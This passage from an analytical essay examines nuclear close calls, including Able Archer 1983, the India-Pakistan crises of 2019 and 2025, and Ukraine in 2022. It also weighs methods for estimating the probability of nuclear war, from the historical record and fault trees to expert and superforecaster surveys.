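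American intelligence missed other signs at the time. Soviet air units facing central Europe had stopped flying, but Western analysts attributed this first to the weekend and then to the 7 November holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution. They noticed the alert only about a week later, when photographs showed armed fighters standing ready at a base in East Germany.

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies assured President Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Perroots disagreed, and his memorandum led to a long review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. The resulting report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The board found that analysts had explained away each unusual Soviet action separately and had assumed that units they had no information about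 had not gone on alert. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

The board acknowledged that some of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984, so it criticized the estimates mainly for their method. It argued that the analysts should have set out the rival explanations and asked how dangerous it would be to reject each one wrongly. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, wrongly dismissing a genuine fear of attack would have been the most dangerous mistake.

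The public learned these facts much later than Perroots did. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the twelve-year effort that got the review released in October 2015. Jones and his co-editors regard the review as the best evidence that the danger was real. The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in an official history in 2021 and later removed it without explanation, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix. The National Security Archive republished the pages in November 2025.

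Miles thinks the review is wrong about what happened in Moscow. The review relied on Western intelligence, while he used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact and interviews with Soviet officials. Much of the alarm in Western accounts comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He described RYaN, a Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from clues such as full parking lots at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. He also said that a KGB telegram had warned of a possible attack during the exercise.

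Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the basic decisions remained to be made, and RYaN's managers settled the final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. The East German military knew the exercise script in advance, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, which had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, discussed domestic business when it met on 15 November. Former officials who would have known about a panic said there had been none, and the first deputy foreign minister said the exercise had never come to his attention.

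This is good evidence about the leaders, and it makes the most dramatic version of the story, that the Kremlin nearly struck first, very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the air force. Miles accepts that some units went on alert but interprets this as routine signaling and holiday caution. He argues that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise's script reached nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have kept it going. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board dated the Soviet flight ban from 4 to 10 November and the end of the alert to about the 11th. If those dates are right, Soviet planes were still on alert during the part of the exercise that could have hidden an attack.

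Soviet officers also expressed concern to one another. In early 1984, a confidential General Staff journal published an analysis of NATO's exercises that described how hard it was to tell training from preparations for a large-scale attack (National Security Archive, 2018). The author may have been exaggerating, since militaries benefit from alarming threats, but he was not writing for Western newspapers. The CIA report released in 2025 leaves open how far the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent war.

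Miles and the board could both be largely right. Soviet leaders probably did not expect an attack, while some Soviet air units probably did prepare nuclear weapons in case one came. The dangerous step would have been for Minter to arm the American planes under his command, because Soviet observers would then have seen real preparations alongside the simulated ones. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from the same NATO alert level that the exercise was simulating. Perroots prevented this by doing nothing, without knowing how much was at stake. He himself could not say how close war had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

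The case also shows how memories of a crisis can change. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them. In 1988 his former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending, and that the Americans should not let it bother them either way. The diary is the better evidence, and it suggests that Reagan understood the Soviets' fear sooner than his intelligence agencies did.

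### India and Pakistan

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called the group's training camp near the Pakistani town of Balakot. Pakistan struck back the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. The crisis eased when Pakistan released him on 1 March.

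Both governments publicly acknowledged the nuclear background. Pakistan announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the Indian navy later said that its nuclear submarines had been on operational deployment. Mike Pompeo, who was US Secretary of State during the standoff, made a more alarming claim in his memoirs, published in January 2023. He wrote that an Indian official woke him in Hanoi to say that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike and that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo wrote that he then reached Pakistan's army chief, who denied this and thought that India was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pompeo credited American diplomacy with calming both sides.

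If this is accurate, each government wrongly believed that the other was preparing to use nuclear weapons, and neither could see how it was affecting the other. But Pompeo was describing his own success, and the American government has released no intelligence to support him. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, objected to Pompeo's disrespectful remarks about the previous minister, but that does not settle what the Indians believed. In 2024 Ajay Bisaria, India's former envoy in Islamabad, wrote that Pakistan had feared an Indian missile attack on the night of 27 February and had sought a call between the prime ministers. Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed his account as fiction. It remains unknown whether either country moved warheads.

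On the day of the air battle, Indian air defenses shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six men on board and a civilian on the ground. This came out quickly, and the air force chief admitted the mistake that October. The shootdown had no nuclear consequences, but it shows how easily crews under pressure can misidentify aircraft.

The fighting in May 2025 was much heavier. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held territory. Bunn (2026) writes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that the conflict that followed was the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states, and that it included the deepest strikes in 50 years. On 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages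 Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A ceasefire took hold that day.

President Trump said he had prevented a nuclear war. India denied that he had mediated, and its foreign secretary told members of parliament that the fighting had stayed conventional and that Pakistan had made no nuclear signals. Pakistan's most senior general, Sahir Shamshad Mirza, also said that neither side had moved toward using nuclear weapons, though he warned of miscalculation in a future crisis. Each account suited the speaker. Trump wanted credit for the peace, India wants to be able to strike without nuclear fears holding it back, and Pakistan wants to look like a responsible nuclear power. Still, the agreement between India and Pakistan is some evidence that neither moved toward using nuclear weapons.

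Another Pakistani official described how the danger could have arisen anyway. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for the Rawalpindi base carried a nuclear warhead. India says this type of missile, the BrahMos, is conventional. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one into Pakistan, and Pakistan waited for an explanation. Waiting would have been much harder in May 2025, with other missiles landing.

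Sanaullah was a politician describing the military's work in public, and he may have exaggerated. But the problem he described exists even if he did, because a country under fire cannot inspect an incoming warhead. Both governments could foresee this danger and fought anyway. Bunn notes that the two countries might blunder into war but have managed to end their recent crises. That record is encouraging, but it covers only a few crises, and the next one will probably start from the level of force both countries accepted in 2025.

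### Ukraine in the autumn of 2022

In June 2022 Ellsberg warned that a leader such as Vladimir Putin would rather escalate than accept a humiliating defeat. That September Ukrainian troops broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv. Putin called up reservists, announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said his threat to use every available weapon was not a bluff. On 6 October President Biden told donors that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

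The estimate behind this fear became public in March 2024, when David Sanger reported in the New York Times that the CIA had put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent or higher if Ukrainian forces broke through and threatened to retake Crimea. Bob Woodward's book *War*, published that October, also gave 50 percent, but if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in the city of Kherson. In March 2025 Adam Entous wrote in the New York Times that US intelligence agencies had first estimated 5 to 10 percent, then 50 percent if the Russian lines in the south collapsed. Bunn gives the Crimea version.

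These accounts agree on the number but not on the condition attached to it. If a collapse had a 10 to 20 percent chance, and nearly all the danger came from a collapse, then a 50 percent chance of nuclear use after a collapse would make the overall risk only 5 to 10 percent. The estimate may therefore have seemed to jump partly because it answered a different question. People tend to drop such conditions when they repeat estimates. Bunn's own slides give Kennedy's guess as a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, although Hellman reads it as a guess about war of any kind.

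There were reasons to doubt the estimate at the time. American officials said publicly that they saw no sign of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons. On 27 October Putin said that Russia had no military or political need to use them in Ukraine. According to Entous, the agencies raised their figure after overhearing the Russian commander, Sergei Surovikin, talk about using tactical nuclear weapons to keep the Ukrainians from reaching Crimea. But a general can talk about using nuclear weapons without an order from the president, and if he suspects that Americans are listening, he may say things to influence them. A nuclear strike on scattered troops would also have gained Russia little on the battlefield and would have angered China and India.

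No nuclear weapon was used, but that is very little evidence that the agencies were wrong, because their estimate was about what would happen after a disaster that Russia avoided. Russia withdrew from Kherson in an orderly way in November, before Ukraine could surround its troops, and Ukrainian forces never reached Crimea.

Even a collapse would have been only a modest test of the estimate. Suppose someone thought the true chance of nuclear use after a collapse was equally likely to be 50 percent or 5 percent. If a collapse had come and Russia had held back, that person should still have given the higher figure about a one-in-three chance of being right. The warning may also have changed the outcome. American officials privately told Moscow that the consequences of nuclear use would be severe, and CIA director William Burns delivered the message in person to his Russian counterpart in November.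 If this made Putin more cautious, the estimate helped prevent nuclear use.

By the same reasoning, an estimate that was far too high would be just as hard to refute. Since the condition never arose, nothing that happened in Ukraine could have shown that 50 percent was an exaggeration. The evidence that might decide the question, such as records of what Putin said to his generals, is in Moscow. Critics of Biden's caution about sending weapons can argue that the figure was too high, but they cannot prove it by pointing out that the condition never arose.

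While Washington watched for a collapse in the south, unrelated incidents opened other paths to nuclear war. On 29 September 2022 a Russian fighter pilot fired a missile near a British surveillance plane carrying up to 30 people over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical fault, and the British defense secretary repeated that explanation to parliament. A year later the BBC reported, citing Western defense officials, that the pilot had mistaken an ambiguous message from his controller for permission to fire, and had missed. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Early reports blamed Russia, but NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile.

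Neither incident was close to nuclear use. The death of a British crew or a Russian strike on Poland would have forced NATO to respond, but several more steps would have remained between that response and the use of a nuclear weapon. In June, Ellsberg had named Russian attacks on Polish supply points as a possible route to nuclear war, but nobody seems to have listed a misheard instruction over the Black Sea.

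### Where the argument holds

| Standoff | What leaders saw at the time | What they missed | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | Soviet commanders saw the alarm and dismissed it | The Americans knew nothing of it | Early 1990s |
| Able Archer, 1983 | American commanders saw part of a Soviet alert | The nuclear preparations in Poland | December 1983 to American intelligence, 2021 to the public |
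| India and Pakistan, 2019 | Air strikes and public nuclear signals | What the other side was really doing with its weapons | Partly in 2023, still disputed |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Missiles landing near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters | How the other side interpreted each missile | Partly within months |
| Ukraine, 2022 | The risk that a losing Russia would use nuclear weapons | Accidents outside the scenario they feared | 2023 for the British plane, 2024 for the 50 percent figure |

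The argument drawn from 1962 fits Able Archer best. American commanders made a decision without knowing a fact that would have mattered, which the public learned 38 years later. The danger was still probably smaller than in October 1962, because no leader on either side wanted to act and nobody was shooting. Petrov's alarm fits the pattern of secrecy, but the danger it revealed was probably small, and the popular story makes it look larger.

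In 2025 and in Ukraine, leaders recognized the main danger, took precautions and, in the Ukrainian case, estimated its probability. Seeing a route to nuclear war did not make it safe or reveal the accidents that could happen along the way, but Dillon could see no route at all. The 2019 crisis may yet turn out to resemble 1962, with each government frightened by a threat the other had not made. The evidence for this is a single memoir until India, Pakistan or the United States opens its files.

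## Can the probability of nuclear war be estimated from the record?

Nuclear war between two nuclear powers became possible in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon. None had happened by August 2026, 77 years later. The American bombing of Japan in 1945 is a poor guide to the risk, because only one side had the weapons. Japan did not know they existed, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out, so fear of them could not have made it surrender before the bombing.

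### What 77 peaceful years show

If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next, the chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)^77, where *p* is the yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.46 |
| 3% | 0.10 |

Going 77 years without nuclear war is about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because someone who thought the two equally plausible in 1949 should now favor the lower one by only two to one. Raising those odds to twenty to one would take about 330 years without nuclear war. The record is more useful against high figures. If the yearly risk were 3.8 percent, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be only one in twenty, so statisticians would call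 3.8 percent the 95 percent upper bound. The record sets no lower bound, since 77 such years would be no surprise if the yearly risk were one in a million.

Both assumptions are false. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, guesses that the worst month of the 1962 crisis held more than 10 percent of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, though it made up 0.13 percent of the time. Suppose that, over 77 years, the risk was 10 percent in 1962 and 0.1 percent in every other year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period would be 83 percent. The average yearly risk would be 0.23 percent, which doesn't match the actual risk in any year.

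Because the yearly risks are small, the chance of avoiding nuclear war over many years depends almost entirely on their total. The upper bound of 3.8 percent is therefore a fair limit on the average yearly risk in the past, but nobody can tell from it whether next year will be more like 1962 or 1995. The years are also not independent, because a bad scare can make governments careful for a while, and a war such as the one in Ukraine can raise the risk for years. Hellman uses a constant rate anyway, because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come. That is reasonable for estimating the risk over a lifetime, but not during a crisis.

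### Can survivors trust a peaceful record?

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record, so anyone who studies it will find no such war, however large the risk was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that for this reason people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that leave no observers occur. Its examples are natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already applied the argument to the whole cosmos. If intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, any beings able to ask about the risk would live on a planet that had escaped by luck for billions of years, even if something sterilized the typical region of space every thousand years.

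Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, replies that the argument leaves out part of the evidence. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) starts with the comparison that makes the argument attractive, a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Her conclusion should depend on all her evidence, including how she came to have that net. Similarly, people can observe only a world that has survived, but a world is more likely to survive this long if catastrophes are rare.

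Thomas's main example is a planet where each generation faces an unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. If the chance of an eruption is one half, survivors will typically find that eruptions struck only about one generation in eleven, because most planets with more eruptions are dead. Ćirković and his colleagues use these numbers to show that the true risk can be 5.5 times what the record suggests. Thomas accepts the arithmetic, but it assumes that the chance of an eruption is one half, and that chance is what the survivors are trying to find out.

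The survivors might look back on eleven generations with one eruption. If the chance of an eruption in each generation is one half, the probability of that record is 0.054 percent. If the chance is one in eleven, the probability is 3.9 percent, about 72 times higher. Both figures include the 10 percent chance of surviving the eruption, so it cancels out when they are compared. The survivors should favor one in eleven over one half just as strongly as someone who tossed a coin eleven times and saw one head.

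Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whatever happened here. She should clearly judge the risk from the observed frequency, and a person on Earth who knows everything she knows has no reason to judge it differently. Some philosophers would object that the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions, and that finding oneself to be a particular person is evidence about how many people there are. Thomas expects this to be the controversial point, but he thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not have to wait until philosophers settle it.

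Thomas's reply seems right, though it matters less for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew about them. Only a war that killed everybody would be missing from the record for lack of observers. The argument about missing observers would matter more for close calls, which resemble the eruptions that life survived. If most close calls led to extinction, the surviving worlds would be those that had seen few. His reply applies there too, but it does not strengthen the evidence from the peaceful record, which still favors an annual probability of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only two to one.

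### Chains of events and fault trees

Before July 2000, no passenger had died on a Concorde, and the supersonic airliner looked like the safest in the world. After one crash, it was statistically the most dangerous, because it had made so few flights. Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, uses the case to argue that analysts can learn about a disaster before it happens. The crash happened in four steps. A tire burst on a piece of debris, the tire ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Concorde tires had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts had data on the first two steps, and they could have estimated the other two from fires on other aircraft.

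Engineers use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Hellman's nuclear examples are much rougher than the Concorde data. He suggests about a 25 percent chance that submarine B-59 would use its nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. For a standoff with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, his first guess is a 50 percent chance that an officer would risk combat, because an American general gave an order that risked it and a British general refused to carry it out. Each estimate rests on a sample of only two people. On B-59, several steps also remained after the captain's order, so 25 percent is probably too high.

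Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war as a whole without relying on these cases, by ruling out figures that seem too high or too low. A risk of 10 percent a year is too high, because the chance of surviving the 66 years he counts would have been about one in a thousand. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, a thousand years would bring about fifteen, and he doubts that the world could get through fifteen crises like the one in 1962. He therefore settles on 1 percent, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

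Hellman's upper limit is sound, but his lower one depends on how dangerous a crisis like 1962 is. If each of fifteen such crises has a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one does is 79 percent, and Hellman is right to reject 0.1 percent. If each has the 1 percent chance that Bundy gave for 1962, the chance that at least one does is only 14 percent.

The estimate of 1 percent is harder to defend. With one major crisis every 66 years, two in three would have to end in nuclear war for major crises alone to produce a yearly risk of 1 percent. In a 2008 paper, Hellman put the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use between 1 and 50 percent. That implies a yearly risk between 0.015 and 0.76 percent, so the rest of his 1 percent must come from other sources. He lists six lesser crises since 2001, including the invasion of Iraq and the fighting in Ukraine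 from 2014, but leaves experts to judge how dangerous they were. The rate of major crises is also uncertain, since one in 66 years is compatible with a true average of one every 20 years or one every 200.

Hellman proposes looking at war games for evidence about the last steps of a chain, which no real crisis has reached. In 2018 General John Hyten, who then headed US Strategic Command, described a game that ended in global nuclear war, but officials had usually held back in the games that McNamara remembered. Players know that nobody will die, so it is unclear how much either result reveals about a real crisis.

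Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler examined a narrower question in a 2013 article, the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They define inadvertent war as one in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their model is a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its possible causes. For war to occur in the model, an early-warning system must give a false alarm, and leaders must believe it and launch.

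Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm occurs once every five years, that one in fifty of these comes during a crisis, and that leaders in a crisis would launch in response to one in ten. Under such a model, the yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.04 percent. Historians can count false alarms and crises, at least roughly, but no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so nobody can measure the last number. If it is one in a thousand instead, the yearly risk falls by a factor of a hundred. The calculation also treats false alarms and crises as unrelated, though nervous crews on alert may be quicker to report an ambiguous signal. And because the model covers only one kind of nuclear war, even a perfect estimate would be a minimum for the total risk of nuclear war.

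### Counting close calls

Andrew Bennett's *Historical Case Study* provides the kind of list that such models need. It identifies twelve episodes since 1945 in which top leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons, and thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorized use. His definitions are deliberately broad. Putting nuclear forces on higher alert in a crisis counts as considering their use, even if leaders meant only to protect the weapons. A false alarm counts as a close call if it reached senior commanders.

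None of the twelve episodes on the list is later than 1973, and American officials took part in all but one, the Soviet border clash with China in 1969. Leaders may have stopped thinking about using nuclear weapons after 1973, and Americans may have thought about it far more than anyone else. But American archives are the most open, and recent files are the most likely to be closed, so the list may partly reflect where historians have been able to look. An updated version would surely include the Russian threats of 2022.

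Estimating the probability of nuclear war from a count of close calls requires a judgment about how dangerous each one was. The fact that they all ended peacefully narrows the estimate only a little. If each of Bennett's thirteen close calls had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance that all would end safely was 88 percent. At 10 percent each it was 25 percent, and at 20 percent each it was 5 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against an average danger of 20 percent or more, but not against 10 percent. Thirteen close calls in 77 years would mean a yearly risk of about 0.17 percent if each carried a 1 percent danger, and about 1.7 percent if each carried 10 percent. People who disagree about whether a false alarm in 1983 was nearly fatal or harmless will therefore reach very different estimates from the same list.

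Bennett thinks case studies can show which paths toward nuclear use deserve more attention, though he does not expect them to produce clear estimates of the risk. Case studies also help with the weakness of fault trees, because a historian can examine how people behaved at each step where a chain of events stopped.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys ask people to estimate the probability of nuclear war directly, without working through the chain of events that could lead to it. The largest survey of nuclear specialists is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The superforecasters were people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments.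 The median expert or superforecaster reported spending nine hours on the two rounds of questions and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

The table sets their answers beside those of earlier surveys that they collected. The last column converts each median into a constant yearly risk.

| Year | Respondents | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
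| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 401 members of the public | The same | 10% | 0.5% |

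The estimates vary partly because the questions differed. A single bomb would count as a nuclear attack under the 2005 question, but under the 2022 and 2024 questions it would count only if it killed millions. Every yearly estimate is below the upper bound of 3.8 percent, so the peaceful record cannot show that any group is wrong. Ten years without an attack did not refute the 2005 group either, because its median answer gave that outcome an 80 percent chance.

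The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In 2024 a quarter of the experts gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 18.5 percent or more. The superforecasters' estimates were closer together, with half of them between 0.15 and 2.3 percent. Those who gave low numbers argued that nuclear weapons had not been used in war since 1945 and that most leaders are rational. Some added that a death toll of 10 million would require attacks on major cities. Those who gave high numbers pointed to new conflicts, new weapons and the decay of arms control treaties.

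The superforecasters have a record of being right, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their skill comes mostly from questions that resolve within one to six months. Nobody has shown that this skill carries over to a rare event twenty years away. People who choose to study nuclear war may be more worried about it than others to begin with, or they may know about dangers that general forecasters overlook. There is no way to tell which explains the fivefold gap until the question resolves.

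For *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, polled 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Of these, 22 percent expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years, and 60 percent of that group named Russia. The 22 percent is the share of respondents who expected nuclear use, though news stories could easily report it as the probability. If all 447 had thought the chance was 30 percent, probably none would have said that they expected it. More than 40 percent of respondents expected another world war by 2036, so evidently many of them think the great powers could fight one without using nuclear weapons.

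### How the answers move

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment ran three workshops to test what happens when experts estimate a chain of events one step at a time. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and forecasters. They considered hypothetical crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from each level to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of nuclear weapons in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state.

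For one of the Chinese scenarios, the estimates of the final outcome differed by a factor of 10^20. If that crisis began anew every second, an all-out nuclear war would occur after eleven seconds on average according to one participant's estimates, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe according to another's. Much of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance gets a total of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1 percent chance gets one in 10 billion, so a modest disagreement about each step produces totals that differ by a factor of 100,000.

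In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to say how a crisis would unfold. Yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war, if it came, would follow the route they thought most likely. For each scenario, the group as a whole named between five and eight different routes as most likely, so most participants must have been too confident.

Participants estimated the risk over the length of the crisis, with no fixed time limit. Some nuclear experts, who expected a war to be fast, said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers. The forecasters mostly expected events to move more slowly and said such a limit would have lowered their estimates. Two people may therefore seem to disagree about the risk when they actually disagree about how long the crisis would last.

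A number mentioned beforehand can also change an estimate, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In experiments the psychologist Scott Plous published in 1989, people who first had to say whether the chance of nuclear war was above or below a high figure went on to give higher estimates than people who had first considered a low one. Anchoring is particularly strong when people have little else to go on, as with nuclear war, where nobody can check an estimate against experience. A historian who has just read Kennedy's "one out of three" may well give a different estimate from one who has just read Bundy's "one in a hundred."

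Careful respondents can also contradict themselves. Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts would change if an event happened and if it did not. If the event would raise the risk, its absence has to lower the risk at least a little, but some answers broke this rule or conflicted with the participant's own written reasons. The researchers dropped fewer than 5 percent of the forecasts for these problems, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped.

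### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee that named seven classes of scenario in 2023 also considered whether the overall risk can be measured. It reviewed methods from game theory to order-of-magnitude estimates like Hellman's but made no estimate of its own. It concluded that past examples are so rare that they provide little direct evidence for calculating a probability. For some parts of the problem, expert opinion is often the only evidence, and experts have biases. The committee called the policy relevance of an overall estimate "unclear", partly because the uncertainties are so large and leaders differ in how much risk they will accept.

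The committee was more hopeful about narrower questions. An analyst can compare how much different options would change a risk without knowing how large the risk is, and the committee thought such comparisons may be more useful to decision-makers and easier to explain. Its examples include whether sabotage of a nuclear facility is a greater danger than a device that exposes people to radiation, which facilities to inspect, and how likely a detector is to pick up radioactive material at a border crossing. Most of these concern terrorism or equipment that technicians can test, which is very different from judging whether bombing a missile site would start a war.

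The surveys give some support to the committee's preference for comparisons. In 2024, the median expert and the median superforecaster differed by a factor of five on the chance of a catastrophe, but both expected fighting between Russia and the United States with 500 deaths to roughly triple it (3.1 times for the experts and 2.8 for the superforecasters). The experts thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear states, would cut the risk by 50 percent, and the superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42 percent. Participants in the Carnegie workshops gave very different totals, but they broadly agreed across the three groups that the later steps mattered most, from a nuclear alert to a nuclear strike and from there to wider nuclear war.

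Forecasters who agree can still be wrong, and nobody can check their comparisons either. Some of the agreement in the workshops comes from the design, because the researchers measured importance by the effect on all-out war, and most routes to all-out war pass through the later steps. Still, a government choosing between two ways of reducing the danger needs only the comparison, on which the forecasters differ least.

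### Why a rough figure still matters

Comparisons cannot show how much effort the whole problem deserves, or whether it is safe to rely on nuclear deterrence indefinitely. James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, thought the country would have to do so "more or less in perpetuity". McNamara thought keeping the weapons indefinitely would end up destroying nations. Hellman points out that even a crude estimate can help decide between these views. If deterrence failed once in 100 million years, about as often as an asteroid large enough to cause extinction hits the Earth, Schlesinger's view would be easy to accept. If the chance of failure were 1 percent a year, a child born now would have a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years.

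| Yearly risk | Chance of nuclear war within 85 years |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters, 2024) | 4% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.24% (nuclear experts, 2024) | 19% |
| 1% (Hellman) | 57% |
| 3% | 92% |

The two groups' 2024 figures are for a war that kills more than 10 million people, and they assume that the risk stays the same after 2045. Someone unsure between two rates should average the results, weighted by how likely each rate seems, rather than pick one. Suppose a person thought 0.1 and 1 percent equally plausible in 1949 and now favors the lower rate by two to one. Averaging the 8 percent and the 57 percent with those weights gives the child about one chance in four. That is closer to the lower figure but still three times as high, because it includes the chance that the higher rate is right.

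Replacing such numbers with words can mislead decision-makers. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30 percent but told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Williams and colleagues, he took that to mean the odds were good. Leaders also act on rough estimates. Antony Blinken, secretary of state for the first three years of the war in Ukraine, said in early 2025 that even a rise from 5 to 15 percent in the possibility of Russian nuclear use was as serious as anything could be. This fear was one reason Washington hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

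Even the lowest recent estimate is alarming. If the superforecasters are right that there is a 1 percent chance of at least 10 million deaths by 2045, the expected toll is at least 100,000 people, or about 4,800 a year. That is many times the number who die in airliner crashes in a typical year, and governments go to great lengths to prevent such crashes.

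## Could the leaders have allowed for routes they could not see?

Kennedy could not have known in October 1962 that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so anyone who blames him for not knowing is judging with hindsight. But leaders can allow for dangers they cannot foresee, much as engineers who cannot list everything that might overload a bridge build it to carry several times the expected traffic. Leaders can keep opposing forces apart, move slowly and choose steps they can reverse. A fair judgment of a leader depends on what he knew, what he could reasonably have found out in time, and how much room he left for dangers that nobody had identified.

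An American forecast about Cuba is one of the clearest tests from 1962 of whether leaders could have allowed for routes they could not see, because the forecasters wrote it down before the outcome, got it wrong and then defended it.

### The estimate of 19 September 1962

Between mid-July and early September 1962, about 70 ships brought Soviet weapons and construction equipment to Cuba, three or four times as many as in the first half of the year. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. They considered whether the Soviets might install medium-range missiles, and agreed that this would bring a considerable military advantage. But they thought a submarine base more likely, and judged either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

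In an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), political scientist Amy Zegart quotes the US intelligence agencies' reasons for doubting that Moscow would base nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets had never put such missiles even in their European satellites, and Moscow would find them hard to control from so far away. A missile base would also need a "conspicuously larger" number of Soviet personnel on the island, and Soviet leaders would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction. By McNamara's later testimony, the first missiles had probably arrived on 8 September, eleven days before the agencies approved their estimate.

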